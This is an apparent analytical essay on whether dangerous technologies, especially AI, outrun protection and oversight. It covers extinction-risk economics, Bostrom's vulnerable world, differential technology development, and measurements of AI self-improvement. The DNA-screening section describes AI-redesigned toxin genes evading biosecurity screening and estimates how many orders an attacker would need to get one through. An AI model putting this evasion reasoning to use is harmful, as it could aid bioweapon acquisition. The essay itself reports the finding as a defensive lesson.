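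For the same growth and danger, how long it is best to run the AI depends on how much people value becoming very rich. If each doubling of income adds the same amount to wellbeing (γ = 1), it is best to run it for 40 years, during which incomes grow more than fiftyfold and there is about a one in three chance that everyone dies. If wellbeing has an upper limit that people approach as they get richer, it is best to stop after four or five years, when incomes are about 50 per cent higher and the chance of extinction has reached about 4 per cent.

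*The Economics of p(doom)* (Growiec and Prettner, 2025) finds a similar divide. Its planner tolerates very little extinction risk when γ is above 1, however much AI speeds up growth, but tolerates much more when γ is 1 or lower. Jones makes an exception for AI that helps people live longer, since people may accept some risk of death in return for a longer life.

Jones's example is about how far to advance technology, and speed doesn't change the risk of reaching a given level. In Trammell and Aschenbrenner's terms, his ζ is 1, so each proportional advance in technology carries the same danger whether it takes a month or a year.

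Their main objection is that Jones treats stopping as perfectly safe. If the world already contains nuclear weapons and engineered viruses, people remain in danger after stopping, and some further progress may reduce that danger. Clancy also thinks a choice between continuing and stopping is too crude, because researchers can work on safety instead. In another model by Jones, researchers increasingly work on safety as people get richer.

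Another problem is that no single planner makes this decision. A company that gets a large share of the profits but bears only a tiny share of the deaths would accept far more risk than the public would.

### An urn of inventions

In 2019, the philosopher Nick Bostrom compared invention to drawing balls from an urn. White balls are beneficial technologies, and a black ball is a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. His vulnerable world hypothesis, quoted in full in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis by Bostrom*, is that continued progress will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely unless governments become much better at preventing it. He defines devastation as the death of at least 15 per cent of the world's population, or a fall of more than half in global output that lasts over a decade.

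His best-known example is "easy nukes". The materials for an atomic bomb turned out to be extremely hard to make, but physicists didn't know that in advance. If anyone could have made a nuclear explosion from common materials, a few angry people in each country could have destroyed its cities.

Such a technology would be dangerous however quickly it was developed. It could come from a field no further ahead than its neighbours, and physicists might understand it completely. The example contradicts the premise that a technology becomes uncontrollably dangerous only when its field is far ahead of the others, but because it is a thought experiment, it shows only that the premise could be false.

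If the balls are independent, drawing them faster doesn't change the total risk, because people draw the same balls sooner. *Enlightenment Values in a Vulnerable World*, an essay criticising Bostrom, argues that they are not independent. For example, a cheap and effective vaccine could make a dangerous virus harmless, and if the vaccine came first, the virus would never be a black ball. The essay concludes that many people should draw at once, because a danger and its antidote may then arrive together.

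This benefit is small unless people draw a large share of the balls at once. Suppose the urn contains 100 balls, including one black ball and one antidote. If people draw one ball at a time, the black ball comes out before the antidote half the time. Drawing two at a time lowers this to 49.5 per cent, and drawing ten at a time lowers it to 45.5 per cent.

The essay also argues that faster progress shortens the wait for an antidote once a danger has appeared. This is more convincing, and it is the state-risk argument again. But people also need time to manufacture and distribute the antidote, and faster research may not shorten that time much.

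Bostrom considers a different remedy, a worldwide system of surveillance and policing able to stop anyone who tries to use a black ball. He describes an extreme version in which everyone wears a device that records them constantly, though he doesn't claim it would be desirable overall. The essay objects that such a state could itself be a catastrophe, since governments committed some of the worst mass killings in history. The Khmer Rouge, for example, executed nearly 20 per cent of Cambodia's population. A world government that abused its power would also have no rival to stop it.

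## Do spillovers bring protection as fast as danger?

Spillovers carry knowledge from a fast field to its neighbours, but this makes people safer only if those working on protection get enough of it in time. The reassuring argument assumes that protection arrives at roughly the same time as danger. We might expect that when both depend on the same advances in biology, as a dangerous virus and its vaccine might.

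### Where the knowledge goes

Knowledge can flow from a fast field into other useful technologies, into protection, or into other dangerous technologies.

The transistor is an example of the first flow. Bell Labs, the research arm of the American telephone company AT&T, invented it in 1947 with telephone equipment in mind. AT&T licensed the design to other firms and was willing to teach them how to make the parts. Customers wanted smaller devices, and by 1953 they could buy hearing aids with transistors.

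Messenger RNA (mRNA) vaccines are an example of the second. Scientists published the genome of the new coronavirus in January 2020, and the American company Moderna gave a volunteer the first dose of an experimental vaccine in mid-March. Moderna could move this quickly because gene sequencing had become cheap and other researchers had already developed tiny fat particles to carry RNA drugs into cells. But scientists had first injected mRNA into mice thirty years earlier, and for much of that time few funders were interested. Although development was the fastest on record, regulators did not authorise the first vaccines until December 2020, when the virus had already killed about 1.5 million people.

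In *Differential Technology Development*, the Oxford researcher Anders Sandberg illustrates the third flow with Pyotr Ufimtsev, a Soviet physicist who in the 1960s studied how to make surfaces that don't reflect radar. His superiors told him the work had no significant military or economic value, and the military censors let him publish it. American engineers translated his book and used it in developing the stealth bomber.

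Secrecy would have slowed that flow. Sandberg reports that American secrecy orders on patents have kept inventions secret, and that other people built less on those inventions even after officials lifted the orders. But secrecy may not last, and it also hides a danger from the people who might protect against it. The mathematician John von Neumann, quoted in Clancy's *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023), guessed that attempts to keep military science separate from open science succeed for perhaps five years.

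Market incentives also affect how much protection gets developed. *Notes on Differential Technological Development* (Nielsen, 2024) describes a "safety loop" that works well when customers suffer the harm themselves and can see it. Three de Havilland Comets, the first commercial jet airliners, crashed within about a year. Airlines and passengers cared a great deal, and other manufacturers quickly learned to build safer jets. The loop works badly when harm is delayed, hard to measure or spread over many people, as it was with leaded petrol. Markets will probably supply too little protection against a catastrophe that has never happened, because customers have nothing to react to.

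### Falling behind

Protection can arrive late every time without falling further behind. Suppose a dangerous technology improves every six months, and it takes 18 months to protect people against each improvement. If separate teams can work on several improvements at once, protection stays three improvements behind. If one agency has to handle them one at a time, it will have dealt with only four of the twelve improvements after six years.

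*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) makes a similar point in general terms. If τ_AI is the time between important changes in a technology and τ_response is the time needed to assess a change and respond to it, then τ_AI < τ_response does not show that the gap is widening. The existing safeguards may already cover the change, or a company may delay using it until better ones are ready. The gap widens when

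rate of growth in capability > rate of growth in control

A constant delay can still become more dangerous if the improvements keep getting bigger. Suppose an attacker's stock of missiles doubles every year, and the number a defender can shoot down follows the same path two years later. The attacker always has four times as many missiles as the defender can stop. When the attacker has 4 missiles, the defender can stop 1, and 3 get through. Several years later, the attacker has 400 and the defender can stop 100, so 300 get through and far more people would die.

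### Changing the order

If protection doesn't reliably keep up by itself, governments and funders could try to speed it up. Bostrom (2002), in *Existential Risks*, called this policy differential technological development. He thought it was probably impossible to permanently stop a technology with large commercial potential, because no ban would be completely effective. An imperfect ban may be good enough for chemicals that destroy ozone, but a single breach might be fatal with a machine that could copy itself in the wild. Still, he thought people could influence the order in which technologies arrive. In biology, for example, he wanted to speed up vaccines, antiviral drugs, protective gear and sensors, and to delay biological weapons for as long as possible.

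Sandberg suggests that people could in principle have invented vaccines before they began long sea voyages, which might have prevented the massive epidemics that European diseases caused in the Americas. People in China were using smallpox inoculation, a precursor of vaccination, by 1549.

Sandbrink, Hobbs and colleagues (2022), in *Differential technology development*, turned Bostrom's idea into a proposal for research funders, regulators and companies. Sandberg was one of the co-authors. They distinguish three classes of protective technology:

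| Class | How it lowers risk | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Safety technology | Modifies the dangerous technology | Locks that stop anyone arming a nuclear weapon without a code |
| Defensive technology | Lowers the risk without modifying the dangerous technology | Vaccines against an engineered virus |
| Substitute technology | Gives similar benefits with less risk | Solar power in place of coal |

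Inventing protection isn't always enough. The United States began introducing locks on its nuclear weapons in the 1960s, but according to Sandberg, many in the military resented them, installation took years, and some codes may have been deliberately set to all zeros.

The policy calls for slowing some technologies and hastening others, and Sandberg thinks the hastening deserves more attention. He finds that bans tend to work when a technology needs large, visible facilities, when few people want it, or when one authority makes the decisions. They tend to fail when people can develop the technology cheaply in small laboratories and have strong reasons to do so. In the 1990s, the US government tried to stop strong encryption from spreading abroad and largely failed, because anyone could copy the code.

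When groups decide independently, dangerous projects are hard to stop and protective ones are easy to start, because either kind goes ahead if a single group backs it. Suppose ten laboratories each have an independent 10 per cent chance of wrongly deciding that a dangerous experiment is worth doing. The chance that at least one goes ahead is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65 per cent. If ten funders each have an independent 10 per cent chance of recognising a valuable protective project, the chance that at least one pays for it is also about 65 per cent.

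Governments may be unable to cooperate enough to delay several dangerous technologies at once. *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* (2022) considers what to do if only AI can be delayed. It concludes that delaying AI by an extra year might still lower total risk, because AI probably carries the largest transition risk. But it concludes that a delay of centuries would be unwise, because safety research would eventually achieve less each year and someone might develop another dangerous technology in the meantime.

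### Screening DNA orders

Biologists can order custom DNA online by sending a company the sequence they want. Someone trying to build a dangerous virus could do the same, so many companies compare each order with the genes of known pathogens and toxins and check who the customer is. This screening is a safety technology because it changes how the companies sell DNA and leaves most customers' research unaffected.

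Sandberg says a technical solution to a social problem tends to work when it acts directly on the cause, people can agree on whether it works, and it improves something that already exists. Screening does well on all three conditions because it stops an attacker from getting one essential ingredient, inspectors can test it by placing fake orders, and companies already have the software.

Screening DNA orders still has gaps. If companies with 80 per cent of the market screen their orders, an attacker can go to one of the others. Laboratories can also buy benchtop machines and make DNA themselves, so screening has to be built into those machines too. Sandberg also thinks that comparing orders with a list of known pathogens will not be enough.

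In October 2025, researchers led by a team at Microsoft reported evidence that he was right. They used AI protein-design tools to rewrite the genes for known toxins on a computer, and the screening software often missed the new versions. They warned the screening companies before publishing, and improved software then caught about 97 per cent of the versions most likely to work. If each of those designs has a 3 per cent chance of getting through, and the chances are independent, an attacker who orders 23 of them has about an even chance of getting at least one through. However, the software would flag about 22 of the orders, which ought to attract attention if they all came from one customer.

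In this case protection caught up quickly because the people who found the weakness wanted to fix it and knew whom to tell. A less responsible team could have used the same tools to find the same weakness.

### When protection and danger share research

Two technologies are coupled if developing one reliably brings the other. In *Can we survive technology?*, Von Neumann (1955) thought that nearly all technologies were coupled. He wrote that useful and harmful techniques are so close together that "it is never possible to separate the lions from the lambs". He concluded that people couldn't stop one dangerous branch for long without stopping all technological progress.

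Bostrom's standard example is brain emulation, which means copying a particular human brain in a computer. Some people hope this would be a safer route to advanced AI than designing a mind from scratch. But in The Conversation's *Five ways the superintelligence revolution might happen*, Bostrom predicts that before anyone achieved a good emulation, emulation research would probably spill over into "neuromorphic" AI, which borrows some of the brain's methods without copying any one brain. According to Eth, who compared the safety of these routes in 2017, Bostrom considers neuromorphic AI the least safe of the three. So funding emulation because it seems safer may produce neuromorphic AI first.

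Australian researchers trying to control mouse populations added a gene to mousepox, a virus related to smallpox, hoping to make the animals infertile. They reported in 2001 that the altered virus killed mice instead, including some they had vaccinated. Nielsen (2024), in *How to be a wise optimist about science and technology?*, points to the worry that a similar change could make human smallpox deadlier. The mousepox researchers had not been looking for a weapon, and they used ordinary tools that vaccine researchers also use.

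The effect of coupling depends on its strength. Suppose a dangerous technology and the protection against it grow at the same rate until extra funding makes protection grow 2 percentage points a year faster. The table shows how long the ratio of danger to protection then takes to halve.

| Share of the extra progress that also helps the dangerous technology | Time to halve the ratio |
|---|---|
| None | 35 years |
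| Half | 69 years |
| Three-quarters | 139 years |
| All | Never |

If spillovers help the dangerous technology more than the protection, the policy worsens the ratio of protection to danger. If they help both equally, the funding speeds everything up, which may still reduce state risk but doesn't change the order in which the technologies arrive.

But protection and danger are often more tightly coupled in research than in the work that follows. A vaccine maker and a weapon maker may both need to know how a virus enters cells, but only the vaccine maker needs clinical trials, factories and a way to deliver a billion doses. Masks, better ventilation and tests for new viruses in sewage require hardly any knowledge that would help someone build a weapon, so a funder worried about coupling can concentrate on these.

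Governments can also limit how widely a technology is used while they work on protection. *Technology Speed Limits* (2026) models a regulator who doesn't know whether a new technology is good or bad. Going slowly gives the regulator time to learn which it is, and gives people time to turn a bad technology into a good one, for example by writing new rules or inventing a vaccine. The model allows for the possibility that this is harder once the technology is widely used. The result is theoretical, and limiting use does little if a single laboratory can cause a catastrophe with the technology.

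### Can anyone tell in advance?

The policy also assumes that people can recognise a protective technology before it exists. Nielsen, a physicist at the Astera Institute, a research organisation, doubts that they usually can. His *Notes* gives five examples:

- **Nuclear retaliation.** The ability to strike back after a nuclear attack lets a country devastate another, but its purpose may be to deter anyone from attacking first.
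- **Missile shields.** A shield looks purely defensive. But a country that no longer fears retaliation may be more willing to strike first, and its rivals may act rashly because they expect this.
- **Brain–computer interfaces.** These could help people keep up with advanced AI, or help companies and governments control people.
- **Vaccines.** An army that has vaccinated its own side can spread a disease more safely. Nielsen still thinks vaccines are protective on balance.
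- **Geoengineering.** Deliberately cooling the planet could limit climate change, but it might also disrupt the Indian monsoon. Bostrom has used forms that one person could carry out alone as an example of what not to develop.

When Nielsen discussed such cases, well-informed people often told him the answer was obvious, but they gave opposite answers. Opinions also change over time. In 2002, Bostrom recommended pursuing both surveillance and superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) because they could reduce many other risks. Nielsen expects surveillance to increase risk by default, and he points out that superintelligence would also increase risk if it helped attackers more than defenders.

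Some of these disagreements are about values, which better forecasts won't settle. Others are about the order in which technologies arrive. Nielsen notes in a later essay that a technology's danger can depend on what already exists. If everyone had had a missile shield before anyone built long-range missiles, the missiles might have been nearly useless, but adding the same shield to an existing nuclear standoff could start a war. So a funder can't simply list protective technologies and pay for all of them. Nielsen also thinks there may be no defence against some dangers, in which case people could protect themselves only by not developing the technology.

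Defenders of the policy reply that funders don't have to get every case right. Sandberg accepts that the Soviet censors got stealth wrong, and recalls that Hiram Maxim, who invented the machine gun, claimed it would make war impossible. But he thinks it is fairly obvious that solar power is good on balance and a new long-lived poison is bad. In his view, prediction is easier when the danger comes from a defining feature of the technology. Physicists could tell that a nuclear weapon would be more destructive before anyone built one, because they knew that nuclear reactions release vastly more energy than chemical ones. Prediction is also easier when a technology improves steadily or spreads slowly enough for people to watch its effects. Sandbrink and colleagues claim only that foreseeing effects and changing the timing of technologies are both "sometimes viable".

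Nielsen largely accepts that some cases are clear, and gives fire-resistant building materials and safer aircraft as examples. The first is less clear than it looks, because asbestos was once a popular fire-resistant building material. Substitutes can also cause problems. *MTBE in petrol as a substitute for lead*, by Krayer von Krauss and Harremoës, examines an additive that oil companies used after governments restricted lead. The additive leaked from underground tanks in the United States and spoiled the taste and smell of drinking water. The exchange was still a good one because the water problem was far less serious than lead poisoning, so a rough judgement that a change is an improvement can be right even when some of its details are wrong.

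Whether rough judgements are good enough depends on how bad the mistakes are. Suppose a funder supports ten projects, and eight of them each reduce the risk of catastrophe by 1 per cent of its present level. If the other two each raise it by 1 per cent, the programme lowers the risk by about 6 per cent. But if one of those two raises it by 10 per cent, the programme does more harm than good. So it makes sense to be much more careful with research that could produce another mousepox than with research on ventilation. Nielsen advises having independent people reassess each project regularly. That would help with such mistakes, but only if funders were willing to stop a project they had already paid for.

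### Has steering worked?

Governments have changed which technologies people use. In *Policy-Induced Technology Adoption*, Kerr and Newell (2001) studied American oil refineries from 1971 to 1995 and found that the type of rule used to phase out lead affected the pattern of technology adoption. But these rules came after leaded petrol had been on sale for half a century.

Solar power is a better example of speeding up a substitute. Governments supported it for decades while it was too expensive to compete. According to Sandberg, the price of solar panels has fallen by about 20 per cent each time the total number shipped has doubled. Ten doublings therefore cut the price by almost 90 per cent, and subsidies that increase sales make panels cheaper sooner. Solar power still came long after coal, so it can only limit the damage from climate change. Sandbrink and colleagues think speeding up a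 substitute can be useful even that late, but a substitute that late would help little against a technology whose first serious accident might be a catastrophe.

Encryption comes closer to what Bostrom had in mind. A powerful enough quantum computer could break most of the encryption that protects messages and bank accounts today. Mathematicians have developed methods that should resist such computers, and the US government published its first standards for them in August 2024, before anyone was known to have built such a computer. The threat was unusually easy to foresee because mathematicians had proved in the 1990s what such a computer could do. Nearly everyone with secrets also wanted protection.

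Even so, the protection may arrive too late for some secrets. Spies can store encrypted messages now and read them once they have a powerful enough quantum computer. If that computer arrives in 15 years, a message sent today with the old encryption that must stay secret for 20 could be read five years too early. In March 2025, Britain's cybersecurity agency advised organisations to finish switching to the new methods by 2035, about a decade after the mathematics was ready.

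Governments can also steer money away from protection. In August 2025, the US health department began winding down 22 mRNA vaccine projects worth nearly $500 million, saying that such vaccines did not protect well enough against infections like COVID-19 and flu. Many vaccine researchers disagreed and stressed how quickly manufacturers can adapt mRNA vaccines to a new virus. Companies and other governments can continue the work, but the decision withdrew money from one of the fastest known ways to respond to a pandemic without slowing anyone who might cause one.

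## Do other fields hold artificial intelligence back?

It takes time to develop protection before a dangerous technology. With AI, how much time there is depends partly on whether its developers have to wait for other fields. According to the reassuring argument, they will, because AI recombines innovations from other fields and would soon run short of new ones.

AI clearly combines advances from other fields. Neural networks, the kind of program behind nearly all recent AI, go back to a 1943 paper by a neurophysiologist and a logician. The chips that run them descend from graphics processors, which companies developed for video games. But AI already has these advances, and other fields could hold it back only where it still needs something from them.

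### What AI still needs

Developers train a language model by feeding enormous amounts of text into a neural network and adjusting the network until it predicts the text well. This takes advanced processors and memory chips fast enough to supply them with data. Only a few companies can make either. Developers also need data centres, electricity, and data the model hasn't already learned from. If they use AI to discover a medicine, someone still has to test the medicine in a laboratory and then in patients.

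*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) collects estimates of how quickly some of these inputs are growing. The total computing capacity of the world's AI chips grows about 3.3-fold a year. Developers had been increasing the computing used to train notable models even faster, four- to fivefold a year, which they can't sustain forever if the supply of chips grows more slowly. Local opposition also stopped at least 20 American data centre projects in the first three months of 2026, and companies have cancelled $85 billion worth of projects in three years.

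Still, growth of 3.3-fold a year is extremely fast for a bottleneck. Much of it comes from making more chips rather than better ones, so AI companies depend more on how many chips manufacturers produce than on their latest discoveries. AI companies can also pay for more chips, much as General Groves paid for what the Manhattan Project lacked. Better models bring in revenue and investment, which companies use to buy more chips to help train even better models.

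If the supply of chips stopped growing, AI could still improve through better algorithms. Between 2019 and 2026, algorithmic progress cut the computing needed to match GPT-2, an early language model, about 700-fold. But many improvements work well only on a large scale. Cunningham and colleagues illustrate an extreme case:

capability = (the lower of algorithm quality and computing) × computing

If both start at 10, capability is 100. Raising algorithm quality to 1,000 while computing stays at 10 leaves capability at 100.

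The real dependence seems weaker than this. One study they cite found that the efficiency of algorithms multiplied by about 2.5 a year for the largest models and by 1.5 a year for small ones. Even the slower rate would multiply efficiency almost 60-fold in a decade. Researchers may also have concentrated on methods that need a lot of computing because they expected to have it. If so, a shortage would lead them to look for other methods.

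### Speed limits outside the laboratory

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, think the most important limits on AI lie outside the companies that develop it. In an essay and a newsletter, both called AI as Normal Technology, they argue that AI does good or harm when people use it, not when it is developed. Before people use it, companies have to build products, workers have to change their habits, and regulators may have to give approval. They expect these steps to be slow where mistakes have serious consequences.

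Narayanan and Kapoor examined about 50 uses of software that predicts what will happen to individuals, such as whether a defendant will commit another crime. Most still relied on decades-old statistical methods, partly because complicated models can fail in unexpected ways. For example, a tool for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, did well in its maker's tests but missed two-thirds of cases in hospitals. People can also adopt a technology quickly but use it little. In August 2024, 40 per cent of American adults used generative AI, but only for 0.5 to 3.5 per cent of working hours.

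Slow use can also slow invention. AlphaZero, a game-playing program, learned chess in a few hours by playing against itself. Self-driving cars also improve with experience, but they took over two decades because developers had to make each version safe enough to drive more widely before it could gather more data. In slides published by the World Bank, Narayanan says the period of learning from the internet is over and AI now has to learn by doing. Much new knowledge about medicine or economic policy would require experiments on people, and societies probably won't let those experiments multiply at the speed of a computer program.

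In *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, the AI Futures Project replies that the boldest users, not the most cautious, determine how fast AI is adopted. Hospitals were slow to adopt prediction tools, but many doctors simply began asking ChatGPT about their patients. The group is most concerned about adoption by governments, armed forces and AI companies themselves. It also argues that self-driving cars took so long because AI learned inefficiently from data, whereas some teenagers drive passably after 10 or 20 hours of practice. It thinks AI's learning could become more efficient.

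The comparison with teenagers shows that fast learning is possible, but not that AI will soon achieve it. Teenagers have had about sixteen years to learn how the world works before learning to drive. The reply is more convincing when applied to AI research, because a company can test a new training method in its own data centre without endangering passengers or waiting for a regulator.

Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that more AI research will necessarily bring proportionate progress, because researchers tend to crowd around popular ideas. For example, they neglected neural networks for decades. Narayanan and Kapoor also expect the automation of research to increase gradually. The AI Futures Project agrees, but notes that a gradual increase can still become very steep. *AI is Not Normal Technology*, another reply, accepts that the effects may arrive gradually at first but denies that this makes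 AI similar to earlier technologies.

Slow diffusion is a good reason to expect slow effects on jobs, but a much weaker reason to expect little misuse, since criminals don't have to wait for offices to reorganise. Narayanan and Kapoor separate the two questions in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI risks require extraordinary government intervention*, where only their argument about jobs depends on the speed of diffusion.

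### Can improvement keep feeding itself?

AI could get furthest ahead of other fields if it did the research that improved it, as Yudkowsky suggested in his debate with Hanson. People now call this recursive self-improvement. In *Against the singularity hypothesis* (2024), Thorstad doubts that it would last long enough to produce machines vastly more intelligent than people.

He thinks many accounts assume extraordinary growth. In one of Bostrom's models, intelligence doubles in 7.5 months, grows a thousandfold in 17.9 months and approaches infinity at 18 months. In 1960, researchers fitted a similar curve to the world's population, which is now a little over 8 billion, and predicted that it would become infinite by 2026.

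Thorstad also expects several things to slow the loop down. Good ideas become harder to find. A billion inflation-adjusted dollars of research produced more than forty new American drugs in the 1950s, but less than one by the 2000s. Bottlenecks also limit progress. If nine-tenths of a process can be sped up without limit and the rest can't be sped up at all, the whole process becomes at most ten times as fast. Chips face physical limits too, since the transistors in the best ones are only about ten times as wide as an atom.

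His remaining reason is that vast increases in computing have produced only modest gains in performance. In chess, Go, protein folding and weather forecasting, performance has improved roughly linearly while computing has grown exponentially.

But this depends on the scale. Chess players measure strength in Elo points, and each 400-point lead multiplies the stronger player's odds by about ten. A program that gains 400 points every few years improves linearly in Elo but exponentially in its odds against a fixed opponent.

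A field can also get far ahead even as its discoveries get harder. Between 1971 and 2014, research on chips became about eighteen times less productive, but the industry spent so much more on it that the number of transistors on a chip kept doubling about every two years. Over 43 years, that multiplies the number by about three million.

Thorstad has a strong case against improvement that accelerates without end, but a weaker one against a large, temporary lead. He accepts that falling research productivity may not severely hinder advances only a little beyond present knowledge. A tenfold speed-up, the most his bottleneck example allows, would still produce ten years of progress in one.

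### Measuring the loop

Cunningham and colleagues ask how much better the next AI model becomes if the present one improves slightly. They break the answer into three parts:

strength of the loop = (effect of research effort on algorithms) × (effect of AI capability on research effort) × (effect of algorithms on AI capability)

If the result is above 1, progress accelerates even without more people or chips, which they call self-sustaining acceleration. If it is below 1, progress that relies on the loop alone gradually slows.

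They estimate that the first part is about 1, because algorithmic efficiency and research effort have both roughly tripled each year. For the third, they use the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), a single score that the research group Epoch AI calculates from many tests. A 1 per cent improvement in algorithms adds about 0.065 points to the score, so the third part is 6.5. The loop reaches 1 if each extra point makes research about 15 per cent more productive, since 1 × 0.15 × 6.5 is approximately 1.

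The middle part is the hardest to measure. Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than its Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025. At that time, studies had not clearly shown that AI helped engineers. In 2026, Anthropic's staff estimated that AI made them four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9 per cent per point, well short of 15 per cent.

Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is very likely too high. In a survey by METR, a non-profit group that evaluates AI models, technical workers reported gains of 1.4 to 2 times. The table shows what different gains over the same 16 points would imply.

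| Gain in research productivity | Gain per ECI point | Strength of the loop | Eventual improvement in algorithms from 1% more research effort |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.4 times | 2% | 0.14 | 1.2% |
| 2 times | 4% | 0.28 | 1.4% |
| 4 times | 9% | 0.56 | 2.3% |
| 12 times | 15% | 1 | No limit |

The last column adds up the repeated effects. If a loop has a strength of 0.56, a 1 per cent improvement leads to another 0.56 per cent, then 0.31 per cent, and so on, for a total of about 2.3 per cent. A loop can therefore more than double the effect of research without being self-sustaining.

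The average may also hide a recent change. If the whole fourfold gain had come during the last nine of the 16 points, the loop would already have reached 1 over those nine. Cunningham and colleagues don't claim this happened, but they think the loop is getting stronger. However, a gain in engineers' productivity overstates the gain in research, because research also needs computing.

Even a self-sustaining acceleration might stop early if AI can improve only some of the processes in training a model. Progress would then come in spurts, each ending when the unimproved processes took up most of the computing power.

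Speed alone doesn't show whether AI self-improvement is self-sustaining. In the model from *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026), progress can be rapid without amplifying itself, and improvements can start to amplify themselves before anyone sees progress accelerate.

### From code to finished software

Programmers have used AI more intensively than almost anyone, so their work is some of the best evidence on whether slower steps hold AI back. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a website for storing and sharing code. It compared people who adopted AI tools with similarly active people a year earlier. The table shows the combined effect of tools that complete lines of code, tools that work alongside the developer, and tools that do whole tasks alone.

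| What developers produced | Output compared with no AI tools |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 times |
| Files changed | 3.9 times |
| Commits (saved sets of changes) | 2.8 times |
| Pull requests (changes submitted for review) | 2.5 times |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 times |
| Releases (finished versions) | 1.3 times |

The gains shrink because people still have to review the code, combine it and decide when it is ready. Demirer and colleagues estimate that AI's output and human effort are very poor substitutes for each other. If the two mattered equally at some stage, their estimate implies that doubling AI's output would raise that stage's output by about 21 per cent, and unlimited AI output would raise it by only 26 per cent. This fits the bottleneck hypothesis much better than the conflicting evidence from whole industries.

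They also looked at four large app marketplaces. The number of new apps rose in most of them, but total use of new apps did not. The study is a poor measure of quality, and it leaves out software that companies write for their own use.

That omission matters for AI research, because an AI company can benefit from a better training program without releasing it. But it still needs computing power to run experiments. By one estimate, about 90 per cent of the computing power that OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, used for research and development in 2024 went to experiments rather than final training runs. If AI designed experiments ten times as fast, the company could not run ten times as many on the same chips, although it might choose better experiments.

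### What AI companies report

In *When AI builds itself*, Anthropic reports that its engineers ship eight times as much code per quarter as they did on average between 2021 and 2025. Demirer and colleagues' results suggest caution about this figure, since they found that 17 times as many lines of code went with only 1.3 times as many releases. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing used to run models to write code had grown 100-fold in six months. This shows that OpenAI is willing to devote a much larger share of its computing to AI labour, but it doesn't measure how much OpenAI benefits.

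Anthropic's threshold for dramatic acceleration is AI speeding up research enough to fit two years of progress into one. In its July 2026 safety assessment of Claude Opus 5, Anthropic concluded that the model had not crossed this threshold and was not close to replacing the company's researchers. It reached a similar conclusion in August and invited METR to check it.

METR spent eleven weeks examining Anthropic's internal data and published its findings in November. 80,000 Hours' *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* summarises them. METR estimated that in October 2026 Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as a year earlier, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. It attributed about 80 per cent of the increase to Anthropic's use of AI in its own research. If both central estimates are right, AI was adding about 0.8 years of progress to each year, slightly below the threshold.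 A few days before METR published, Anthropic told prospective investors that it "may imminently meet" its definition.

Hyperdimensional's *Iron Makes Iron*, by a writer who works at OpenAI, describes two objections: Anthropic removed a lot of data from the public report, and its spending on computing has grown even faster than its models' capabilities. METR concluded that additional computing did not explain the change. But Anthropic withheld most of the reasoning behind the 80 per cent figure, so outsiders can't check it. The finding also concerns well-specified tasks, which are easier to measure than scientific judgement.

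Public scores do not show a similar doubling. According to Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, the best ECI score rose about 90 per cent faster after April 2024 than before, but this change began before developers had coding agents like today's. A later Epoch AI analysis found a steady rise of about 14 points a year between September 2024 and September 2026. METR could see three unreleased models, so it may have detected a change not yet visible in public. Anthropic may also have sped up without the whole industry doing so.

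| Evidence | Who measured it |
|---|---|
| Eight times as much code per engineer | Anthropic, about itself |
| Fourfold productivity gain | Anthropic's staff, about themselves |
| 100-fold rise in the share of research computing spent on AI coding | OpenAI, about itself |
| Threshold not crossed in July 2026 | Anthropic, about itself |
| Progress about twice as fast | METR, using Anthropic's data |
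| 30 per cent more software releases | Demirer and colleagues, using GitHub and Microsoft data |
| About 14 ECI points a year | Epoch AI, using test scores |

Other companies make similar statements with less detail. *2027*, a personal blog by The Random Archivist, reports that Google's chief executive told investors in October that AI was already speeding up the training and release of Google's models. It also reports that in November OpenAI rated one of its models "High" for self-improvement. Neither statement lets outsiders work out how much of the progress came from AI.

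On this evidence, other inputs hold AI back, but not enough to keep it level with other fields. The loop is probably not self-sustaining yet, though METR's finding suggests it may already be strong enough to make a large difference. AI can also get further ahead without such a loop, as long as companies can keep buying more chips.

### What AI gives to other fields

AI can also help slower fields catch up. In October 2026, OpenAI published 722 mathematics manuscripts written by an unreleased model. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI publishes 722 maths papers written by a model it has not released*, many included proofs in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. OpenAI warned that results without such proofs might contain errors.

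Biology is harder to check in this way. In September 2026, Reuters reported Anthropic's announcement that Claude had helped discover a new enzyme system. But in The New York Times's *Did Anthropic's AI really make a scientific discovery on its own?*, a research group in Copenhagen says it had studied the system for four years and shared its findings with Claude. If so, AI depended on the group's laboratory work for part of the discovery. Claude may still have contributed, but not all of the discovery would count as a spillover from AI to biology.

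Cunningham and colleagues expect rapid progress to favour work that a computer can check without input from the outside world, such as software, games and mathematics. If they are right, AI may advance some fields quickly while others fall far behind. For example, toxicologists can use AI to search medical records for signs that a chemical causes cancer after twenty years of exposure, but those records don't exist if the chemical has been in use for only five years.

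## Has artificial intelligence outrun understanding and governance?

The developers of a language model choose the data and the training method, but the training process sets the billions of numbers that determine what the model does. Nobody can yet read those numbers the way an engineer can read a blueprint and calculate how much weight the bridge will carry. Developers learn what a model can do mainly by testing and watching it, so the knowledge gap in AI depends a great deal on how good the tests and monitoring are.

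### How long a task can a model finish?

The best-known measure of AI progress is the time horizon. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines a model's 50 per cent time horizon as the length of task at which it should succeed half the time. The length is how long a human expert takes, not how long the model takes. METR pays professionals to do tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, gives the same tasks to the model, and fits a curve to the results. A simple version of the curve is

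chance of success = 1 ÷ (1 + (task length ÷ *h*)^*k*)

Here *h* is the time horizon, the task length at which the chance of success is one half, and *k* sets how sharply that chance falls as tasks get longer.

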